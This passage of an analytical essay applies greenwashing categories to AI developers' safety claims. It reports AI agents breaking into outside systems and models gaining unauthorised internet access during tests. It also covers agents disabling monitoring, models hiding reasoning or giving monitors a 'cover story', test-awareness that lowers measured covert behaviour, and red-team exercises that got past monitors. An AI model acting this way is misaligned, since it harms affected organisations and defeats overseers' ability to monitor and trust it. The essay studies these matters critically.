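These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as intellectual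 property, and that in a footnote the company called METR's assignment "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the four choices good and is glad the work is happening, but he concludes that the work doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

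OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In its announcement, it linked the programme to a different promise, the White House accord of late September, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in dispute with the company, but critics can see the gap between the pledge and the programme without his account, because the assessors' terms are public.

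Policy-practice decoupling doesn't fit this case neatly, because OpenAI has done part of what it promised. It has let outside evaluators in, but it has not yet provided the "employee-like access" it also promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a critic in December 2026 can't rule out a slow start, just as BP's critics couldn't after the Macondo explosion. A coder could avoid guessing at OpenAI's plans by recording how much of the promise it had kept by a given date.

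Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to its promise, at least in access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist John Strand calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week, while Jacob Krell, another specialist, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Results will also take time, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report but nothing described as the embedded team's work.

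Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also signed the White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is a much lower standard than employee-level access, because a company could meet it with a single contract on whatever terms it liked. A later finding that Google had kept its promise and OpenAI had broken one therefore wouldn't show that outsiders could see more at Google.

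Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year. This may be ad bluster, the company-level type in which a company advertises a side project. Readers can't tell whether the effort is major or minor without knowing each company's total spending and what it counts as safety. BP's advertisements for low-carbon energy similarly didn't show how large that work was relative to the rest of its business.

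### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and describes the policy as the first of its kind. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presumably reasoned that a pause by one company achieves little if an equally capable rival carries on.

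Policy-practice decoupling doesn't fit Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, because it requires a company to be violating a policy that is still in force. Unless the conditions for a pause had already arisen before then, Anthropic replaced a promise without breaking it. Scanlan's "broken promises" doesn't fit for the same reason. A coder using only these categories would have to report that nothing happened, although Anthropic had removed one of the strongest commitments in its policy.

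Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended this kind of revision in advance. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compares companies' safety commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Companies often mark such commitments as preliminary. He argues that waiting for a thoroughly justified policy could take decades, so critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

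That is a good argument for revising a test or threshold that turns out to be badly designed, but a weaker one for revising a promise to pause. A promise to pause is valuable because it applies when stopping is expensive, and a company that can withdraw it as that time approaches hasn't bound itself to much. Between 2023 and 2026, employees, customers and legislators may have made decisions assuming that Anthropic would stop. Whether the old promise misled them depends on how clearly Anthropic had warned them that it might change.

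Still, openly withdrawing a promise is different from quietly ignoring it. Readers of version 3.0 can see that Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing whenever its safeguards are inadequate. The typology needs a separate label, perhaps "withdrawn promise", with the date and the company's reason. Otherwise coders have to choose between calling the change deceptive and not recording it.

### Calling for rules and lobbying about them

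In the company-level list, political spin means influencing governments to benefit the company at the expense of sustainability or, in this case, safety. AI developers often discuss regulation publicly. Around the time of the Paris AI summit, Anthropic argued that governments need to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable". The same month, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda whose priorities include the safety, security and accountability of frontier models.

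Anthropic's lobbying matched its statements in at least one documented case. In 2025 it lobbied against a provision in a Republican tax bill that would have suspended state regulation of AI, which put it at odds with the Trump administration. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) also reports critics' view that Anthropic uses safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its valuation. These critics object even though the company's words and conduct agree in this case. Safety rules could both protect the public and burden Anthropic's smaller competitors, and the lobbying record doesn't reveal which effect the company wanted.

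OpenAI's record is harder to classify. In 2024 it endorsed a Senate bill that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a role in setting federal rules, just as it was promising the institute early access to its next model. TechRadar found it plausible that this was an attempt at undue influence, but also that it was innocent. OpenAI spent more than three times as much on lobbying in the first half of that year as in all of 2023. The increase shows that it wanted more influence, but not how it meant to use it. US lobbying disclosures list the amounts spent and the bills lobbied on, but companies don't have to state which side they took.

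By October 2025 Meta was funding super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports an expectation that these committees and a similar group would push for industry-friendly rules, much as an earlier group had done for cryptocurrency, though it expresses doubt that the earlier group had swung elections. A year later Meta signed the White House accord, which signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

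Meta's spending is consistent with its signature, whereas General Electric advertised its environmental work while lobbying against clean-air requirements. Under the definition, someone who thinks the rules Meta opposes would make AI safer can call this political spin, even if nobody has formed a false belief about Meta. The category seems to sort developers more by their politics than by their honesty. It would work better if it applied only when a company publicly supported a particular rule while working to defeat it. None of these records shows a company doing that.

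### When a voluntary framework becomes a duty

"It's the law, stupid!" covers companies that present a legal duty as an achievement. It should be easy to apply to safety frameworks, because the dates when the law changed are known. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, no law required one. The European Union has imposed safety duties on the developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

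A developer could therefore correctly call its framework voluntary in 2024, but the same statement would be at least partly wrong in 2026. Some of a framework may still be voluntary, because a company can go further than the law requires. It must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk, for example, but it may also volunteer stricter thresholds. To apply the category, a coder has to separate the required parts of a document from the rest, which takes more legal knowledge than finding out whether a factory has to report its toxic releases.

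None of the pledges described above fits this category. Giving embedded evaluators an employee's access goes beyond what California requires, and OpenAI presented its programme as support for a commitment it had already made at the White House. The clearest candidate would be a launch post from 2026 that praised a company for choosing to publish its framework.

### A risk report that a reader could answer

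In fuzzy reporting, a company uses its own report, where readers can't answer back, to twist the truth or improve its image. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that its models' risks are acceptable. One section of the February 2026 report covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research.

METR (2026) reviewed the section in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In earlier research, METR had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

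According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The section isn't fuzzy reporting by the usual definition. A weak argument doesn't show that Anthropic twisted the truth, and a company that only wanted to improve its image would be unlikely to have given a critic this much material. But the definition combines two problems that can occur separately. Whatever Anthropic's motives, readers of the February report received an inadequately supported conclusion and had no expert reply to it until May.

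Outside reviewers have reasons to be tactful too. METR also ran a pilot risk assessment with several companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the need for good relationships with them affected the work. METR let companies leave the project without public notice, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR is unusually candid about these concessions, which mean that a favourable outside report needs the same scrutiny as the company's own.

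### Did the tests measure the risk?

The survey is a good example of possible means-ends decoupling, in which a company does what its policy requires but the work does little for the policy's goal. Anthropic published the risk assessment it had promised, but if METR is right, part of the evidence in it had little bearing on the risk.

Many other tests have this weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that the problem grows when evaluators move from single models to multi-agent systems, because each step adds sources of variation. A developer can run every evaluation in its framework on time, report the scores honestly, and still know little about what its agents will do in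 a customer's network. OpenAI recognises at least part of the problem in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and recommends designs that could validly assess newer ones.

Monitoring can be tested more directly, because a person can act as the misbehaving model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Determined testers could still get past OpenAI's monitors, even though the company was running them as promised and at considerable expense.

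These results show that a company can truthfully say "we monitor our agents" without disclosing how much misbehaviour its monitors catch. They don't show that monitoring is useless, because stress tests are designed to find holes and a company can close the ones it learns about. A more useful claim would give the share of planted violations that the system detected, preferably before and after the fixes.

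The same test applies to the embedded evaluators. If OpenAI extended Slack access to everyone, it would close most of the gap between its promise and its practice. Whether the models became any safer would depend on what the evaluators found and what OpenAI did about it. If the evaluators wrote excellent reports that changed no decisions, that would be means-ends decoupling, and no one could tell from an access agreement in advance whether it would happen.

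### Where the grid gets stuck

Delmas and Burbano's grid classifies companies by how well they perform and whether they communicate positively about their performance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have all made favourable statements about their safety work, so all five belong in the row for positive communication. Whether each is a greenwashing company or a vocal green company depends on its safety performance, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

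Incident counts, an obvious measure of conduct, can depend on what a company reports about itself. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office more than 80 losses of control over autonomous agents in its tests. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

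The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret because it has no denominator. Readers would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how it defined a loss of control, and how many incidents other developers would have found if they had searched as hard. A company with 80 known incidents and good detection may be safer than one with three known incidents and poor detection. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This is a fair reply to the comparison with other companies, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment it should have known was insecure.

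Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. This is the closest thing so far to an official accusation of company-level safetywashing. It rests on California's general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and no court has ruled on it. Some of OpenAI's statements are much easier to test than others. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an OpenAI post in which Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". No incident could refute that statement, but one could refute a specific assurance that a test environment was isolated.

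Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. The grid has no row for companies that publicise their own faults. A coder who counts every safety statement as positive communication would treat OpenAI's reports of failures like its advertising, while counting only favourable statements would leave the reports out. Delmas and Burbano assumed that such openness would be counterproductive for a poor performer. A lawsuit that uses OpenAI's disclosures against it supports that assumption, though concealing the incidents could have ended much worse.

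The grid works better for a single promise than for a whole company. OpenAI communicated positively about its 2023 compute pledge but, according to all of Kahn's sources, performed poorly on it. On outside access in autumn 2026, Anthropic performed better than OpenAI. Classifying whole companies will require something like the assessments that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes, in which third parties would rigorously examine leading developers' safety and security practices.

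### Does a document that looks like science seem safer?

The remaining category is executional deception, which in greenwashing relies on nature imagery such as waterfalls. AI developers rarely use such imagery, but many of their safety documents resemble research papers, with abstracts, charts and appendices. Some run to hundreds of pages, and developers give their risk levels technical names such as CB-2. Any of these features could make a company seem more careful than its evidence justifies. But a reader who sees 186 pages on catastrophic risk may well conclude instead that the product is dangerous.

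There seem to be no experiments on whether the format, length or vocabulary of a safety document changes how safe people think its developer is, so the executional category appears untested for AI. The French car studies give some reason to suspect an effect, because people who couldn't interpret an emissions figure rated the brand as greener just for displaying one. But green ink didn't have the effect common sense would predict in those studies, so it would be risky to guess how a safety document's presentation affects readers.

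Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, then describe that test in a plain one-page note, a document laid out like a research paper, and a long report full of named risk levels. None of the versions would state the refusal rate. Readers randomly assigned to each version would estimate how many harmful requests out of 100 the model refuses. If readers of the research-paper version guessed 95, readers of the note guessed 85 and the true figure was 84, the layout would have misled people even though every statement in it was true. The researchers would need to recruit legislators and journalists as well as customers, because few customers open system cards.

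## Which AI safety statements fit no greenwashing category?

An experiment on how a safety document's format affects readers needs a true refusal rate to compare with their guesses, but many safety claims have no such figure to check them against. A commenter raised this objection to *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), the second of the two essays that brought the greenwashing analogy to AI safety. The commenter wrote that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but it is very hard to look at an AI company and say objectively that it is "doing it wrong". The commenter also feared that people would use the new word as a bludgeon against anyone who disagreed with them about the best approach to safety.

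Vaintrob shared that worry but doubted that people know the right approach to climate or humane food as well as the objection implies. Her doubt is reasonable, because measuring a factory's carbon emissions doesn't settle whether its owner should halve them or close the factory. Tests can similarly measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. However, physics explains how emissions cause warming, while nobody knows how a refusal rate relates to the chance of a catastrophe. The objection is therefore strong against verdicts on whole companies but much weaker against specific claims.

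Agreeing on a metric wouldn't necessarily help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one indicator for setting common safety standards. *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (Liu, 2026) reports that he gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and observed that models below 0.8 had begun to show breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model, but it doesn't directly measure safety, just as a car's engine power doesn't measure its emissions.

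### Known, unchecked and unknown

Sometimes a developer knows the truth and misreports it, as when Anthropic's summary gave a risk as "low" and the full system card said "very low". In other cases the developer could find out but hasn't looked, for example at whether a test environment really has no internet connection. And sometimes nobody knows, as with the chance that a future model will resist shutdown. The greenwashing categories work differently in each case:

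| Category | The developer knows | Nobody has checked | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Works | Works | Works |
| False label | Works | Works | Works |
| No proof | Works | Works, and suggests what to check | Flags reassurance and alarm alike |
| Fibbing | Works | Works only after a check | Works only for what the developer says about its own evidence or beliefs |
| Hidden trade-off | Works | Misses drawbacks that nobody has looked for | Works only for evidence that the developer already has |
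| Lesser of two evils | Works | Works only after someone tests both models | Depends on disputed estimates |
| Broken promises | Works | Works after an audit | Works for promised conduct, not promised results |

Even when nobody knows the risk, a developer knows what it has tested and what it believes. If it privately estimated a 20% chance of a serious accident and published 2%, it would be lying about its belief, whatever the true risk was. Outsiders would need internal documents or a source inside the company to find out.

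A company may not have a single belief, though. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. An executive who then expressed confidence in public might be sincere even if many employees disagreed.

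A similar difficulty appears in the discussion under Vaintrob's essay. One researcher may work on sexist AI outputs to learn how to stop AI from killing everyone, and another because sexism is bad in itself. A third may choose the topic because preventing extinction seems too hard. A commenter added a fourth, who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy and wants to prevent nearer dangers. All four could truthfully write "I work on AI safety". Asking the vagueness question can get them to name the harm they are working on, but it can't settle which harm matters most.

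### Warnings that a product is dangerous

Critics think AI developers' warnings about their models also advertise how powerful those models are. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but declined to release it to the public, writing that the consequences of its hacking abilities could be severe. It gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

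Some readers took the warning at face value. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI that can "break into almost any computer on Earth". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports more independent evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. But the simulated targets lacked many real-world protections, and Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

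Others saw Anthropic's Mythos announcement as promotion. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the accusation by Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that openly available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting. Two months later, Anthropic added guardrails and sold the technology to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this pattern "scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld its GPT-2 model. Several people who later moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

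In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes a critic who suspects that Anthropic spreads fear to get regulation that suits it. He also quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who calls warnings like Anthropic's "business negging", after the practice of attracting someone with negative remarks.

The release in June fits both readings. Anthropic may have needed two months to build adequate safeguards, or the model may never have been too dangerous to sell. Martin told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting calamity, so a warning alone is weak evidence of candour, though it can be both accurate and good for business. Holding back a finished model is better evidence because it probably costs revenue. The institute's result is better still because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

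The seven questions don't cover exaggerated warnings, because they test for claims that make a model seem safer than it is. Greenblushing, in which a company claims too little, is closer, but a developer that exaggerates its model's dangers also exaggerates the model's power. AI washing fits better, since it covers overstated capability. Scanlan's "fearmongering" fits only warnings about what will happen to people who don't support what is being promoted.

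Warnings to investors are a special case because American law requires companies selling shares to disclose risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Since disclosure is required, the warning is weak evidence of either candour or marketing. The length of the risk section is also weak evidence. It runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, but the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, runs to 50,400.

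The same filing does contain something closer to fearmongering. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step toward reducing the risks it believes AI poses, which links the danger to a reason to invest. Whether this misleads anyone depends on whether a richer Anthropic makes the world safer, and people who accept the entire risk section can still disagree about that.

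### Promises that depend on an "if"

When Mills asked about the employees' fears, an Anthropic spokesperson answered that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that "could" slow the release of models. Neither statement commits the company to anything, and both count as vague under the vagueness question. Anthropic's spokesperson also said, more usefully, that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

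A promise with "will" is harder to classify. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model reaches a certain capability before adequate safeguards are ready. Until that happens, the developer has neither kept nor broken the promise, so "broken promises" doesn't apply. If it happens and development continues, the promise is broken. But the developer often decides whether the condition has been met, and it can also change the threshold or withdraw the promise first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

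Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a conditional statement about other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes him as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, although he also called the current fears a distraction. The condition is unclear, so Huang's supporters and critics could disagree about whether a break-in by an AI agent proved a model unsafe.

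### Putting a number on catastrophe

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Neither a good outcome nor a disaster would refute this estimate, because it allows for both. It therefore counts as vague under the test of what finding would make a statement false. That classification is unfair, because 25% is much more informative than "low".

Forecasters deal with this problem by scoring many predictions together. Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated incidents, such as a serious leak from a particular system within a year. About two should happen. If eight happen, the developer was either wrong or very unlucky, because with accurate estimates, eight or more incidents would happen in only about one in 2,400 such sets of predictions. Estimates of a global catastrophe can't be scored this way because there is no comparable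 series of events. A good record on small incidents might make a developer's estimates of catastrophe more believable, but the causes could be quite different.

A deadline makes a prediction easier to check, though not always easy. According to Mint, Amodei warned in September 2026 that in six months to a year, AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents. If nobody has seen such a swarm by September 2027, he could still be right, because he predicted a capability, not an attack. Researchers would have to test the capability in a closed copy of a large network and argue about how well the copy represented the internet.

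Estimates in different documents can also look contradictory when they aren't. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its Risk Report but warns investors of existential risks in its prospectus. Both can be true, because "low" describes probability and "existential" describes severity. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also told investors that it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. That is also compatible with a low estimate, but someone who reads only the Risk Report's conclusion may get a very different impression from someone who reads only the prospectus.

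### Test environments that were not isolated

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in six runs had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a connection open. Anthropic writes that neither company knew about it. The earliest incidents date from April, about three months before the review.

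The instructions weren't safety claims, because they were addressed to models, not the public. But suppose a developer in this position had publicly stated in May that its test environments were isolated. The statement would have passed the question about contradictory records until the disclosure appeared on 30 July, and counted as fibbing from then on. If the statement was an honest mistake, researchers who think greenwashing requires intent would reject that label, but Koch and Denner's definition would still include it.

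The "no proof" category would have been more useful in May. Asking how the developer knew that the environments were isolated would have been the right check, since Anthropic writes that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An honest mistake therefore doesn't need its own category, but a coder should record when the developer learned the truth. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and published them six days later. Repeating the assurance during those six days would have been much worse than making it in May.

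The disclosure also contains a comparison that resembles the "lesser of two evils" category. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas its own used a connection that was already open. It adds that its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. But Anthropic also reports that an older model identified systems as real and continued its attack, and it cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents. Because the disclosure includes these unfavourable facts, the comparison is open to challenge but not obviously misleading.

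### A model without a system card

A coder who collects statements will miss a developer's silence. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, so publishing nothing about such a release could now break the law.

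The law on release documents leaves a gap in disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they have released, and unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers one of these systems, but readers can't tell which others remain undisclosed.

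Greenwashing research offers a way to record when companies don't mention a problem. Greenpeace examined 2,325 social media posts by 22 European oil and gas companies, carmakers and airlines from the summer of 2022. Only a handful explicitly mentioned climate change, despite that summer's heat waves, droughts and wildfires. Greenpeace reported this "climate silence" separately from greenwashing.

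To identify silence, researchers need a list of what a company could reasonably have been expected to publish. For AI, they could list every model release and check whether a model card appeared on the same day, later or never. But they couldn't tell from a missing card whether the developer had bad results, hadn't run the tests or was slow. They would need to know this before using the labels "silent brown company", which requires poor performance, or greenhushing, which requires good work that the company keeps quiet about.

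### When the model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the model more often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models were less likely to act covertly if it described the situation as a test. The 0.4% figure was accurate for the tests, but it might therefore understate the rate of covert actions in ordinary use.

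A formula shows how large the difference could be:

Misbehaviour rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of tasks that the model takes to be tests, a is how often it misbehaves in those tasks, and b is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose a is 0.1% and b is 5%. If the model recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.08%. If it mistakes only 10% of ordinary tasks for tests, its rate in use will be 4.51%. A successor that recognises 98% of tests will score about 0.2% and look more than five times safer, even if its behaviour in use is unchanged.

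Newer evidence points to related problems. Mills' sources say, without giving figures, that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a "cover story". Astra could also evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to.

In Anthropic's July incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems to be part of a test. One model noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A model's belief that it is being tested therefore doesn't always improve its behaviour, and in a hacking exercise it can make an attack seem harmless.

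"Deceptive manipulation", the type of greenwashing that researchers added after the Volkswagen scandal, requires a company to alter its practices so that its claims look true. People at Volkswagen wrote software that made its cars behave differently in tests. A language model can learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it, and its developer may have no reliable figure for its behaviour outside tests. In that case, "deceptive manipulation" doesn't fit a safety claim based on the test results.

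If the developer knows that the model recognised most of the tests as tests but publishes only the score, it has left out something important, and the existing category of omission applies. A developer that publishes both facts has been candid, but nobody can yet calculate how often the tested behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### New categories or better risk assessment?

One test of whether a statement needs a new category is to imagine a reader who knows everything the developer knew when it made the statement. The problem is one of communication if that knowledge would settle whether the statement was misleading, and one of risk assessment if informed readers would still disagree because they estimate the danger differently.

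| Statement | Closest existing type | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a product is dangerous | Fearmongering if it urges people to buy in; AI washing if it overstates capability | No new category, but an independent test of the danger |
| A conditional promise | Vagueness before the condition occurs; broken promises afterwards | A "condition not met" status, with the date |
| A probability of catastrophe | Fibbing, if it differs from the developer's own estimate | Risk assessment |
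| A sincere statement later shown to be false | No proof before the discovery; fibbing afterwards | The date on which the developer learned the truth |
| No system card | Omission, greenhushing or a silent brown company | A new category for missing documents |
| An accurate result from a test that the model recognised | Omission, if the developer knew and left it out | A new category for test-dependent results, and evidence from ordinary use |

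Of the six cases, only missing documents and test-dependent results need a new category. The tests for statements can't detect a missing document because it isn't a statement. A test-dependent result needs a label because the evidence can misrepresent how the model behaves in use even when the wording is accurate and the author is candid. That label would describe the evidence without implying that anyone was dishonest.

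An estimate of the probability of catastrophe may not fit any greenwashing category. Two experts with the same documents could honestly put the risk at 1% and 25%, and a typology of misleading statements would not help a reader choose between them.

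## Would two people classify the same statement alike?

Two experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree that a statement about it is vague. Researchers can test this by measuring inter-coder agreement, which is how often people who independently classify the same statements reach the same result. If agreement is low, a finding that one company makes more vague claims than another may reflect only who read which company's documents.

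The simplest measure is the percentage of statements on which two coders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha, which Koch and Denner used for definitions of greenwashing, has a similar scale and works for more than two coders.

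### 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.23

In this invented example, two coders judge 200 safety claims and either flag or clear each one.

| | Second coder flags | Second coder clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 193 | 3 | 196 |
| First coder clears | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 196 | 4 | 200 |

The coders agree on 194 of the 200 claims, or 97%, but each flags 98% of the claims. Two people who flagged claims at random at that rate would both flag 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of them and both clear 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, so they would agree on 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. If each coder had flagged half the claims, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

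A scheme that flags nearly everything can therefore look reliable without distinguishing acceptable claims from unacceptable ones. Of the seven claims that at least one coder cleared, both coders cleared only one, so a developer would have a single agreed example of an acceptable claim.

The kappa of 0.23 is also fragile, because it depends on the one claim out of 200 that both coders cleared. If each coder still cleared four claims but they had none in common, kappa would be −0.02, about what guessing would produce. If they had two in common, it would be 0.49, which suggests moderate agreement.

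A low kappa doesn't prove that the scheme is bad, though. Perhaps 98% of the claims really were misleading, and the coders disagreed about a few borderline ones. Researchers need to include some claims they already know to be sound, so they can tell whether the scheme flags everything or the sample was mostly misleading.

### Studies that flag almost everything

Two 2026 studies of climate claims produced results close to the invented example. The first used questions from a greenwashing framework that Noémi Nemes and colleagues published in 2022. The news site Sentient reports that the researchers found signs of greenwashing in 1,213 of 1,233 environmental claims by meat and dairy companies, or 98%. Two coders who each flagged claims at random at that rate would agree on nearly 97% of them. The second study, *Red Flags in Green Promises*, assessed more than 4,000 companies and found at least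 one of seven risk indicators at 96% of those with climate pledges.

Classifying a company as greenwashing for a single fault makes such rates likely. If seven indicators were independent and each applied to 37% of companies, 96% of companies would have at least one. Real indicators probably overlap, but no single indicator has to be common for most companies to have at least one. The rule can also hide disagreement, because two coders can both classify a claim as greenwashing when one flags it as vague and the other flags it as unproven.

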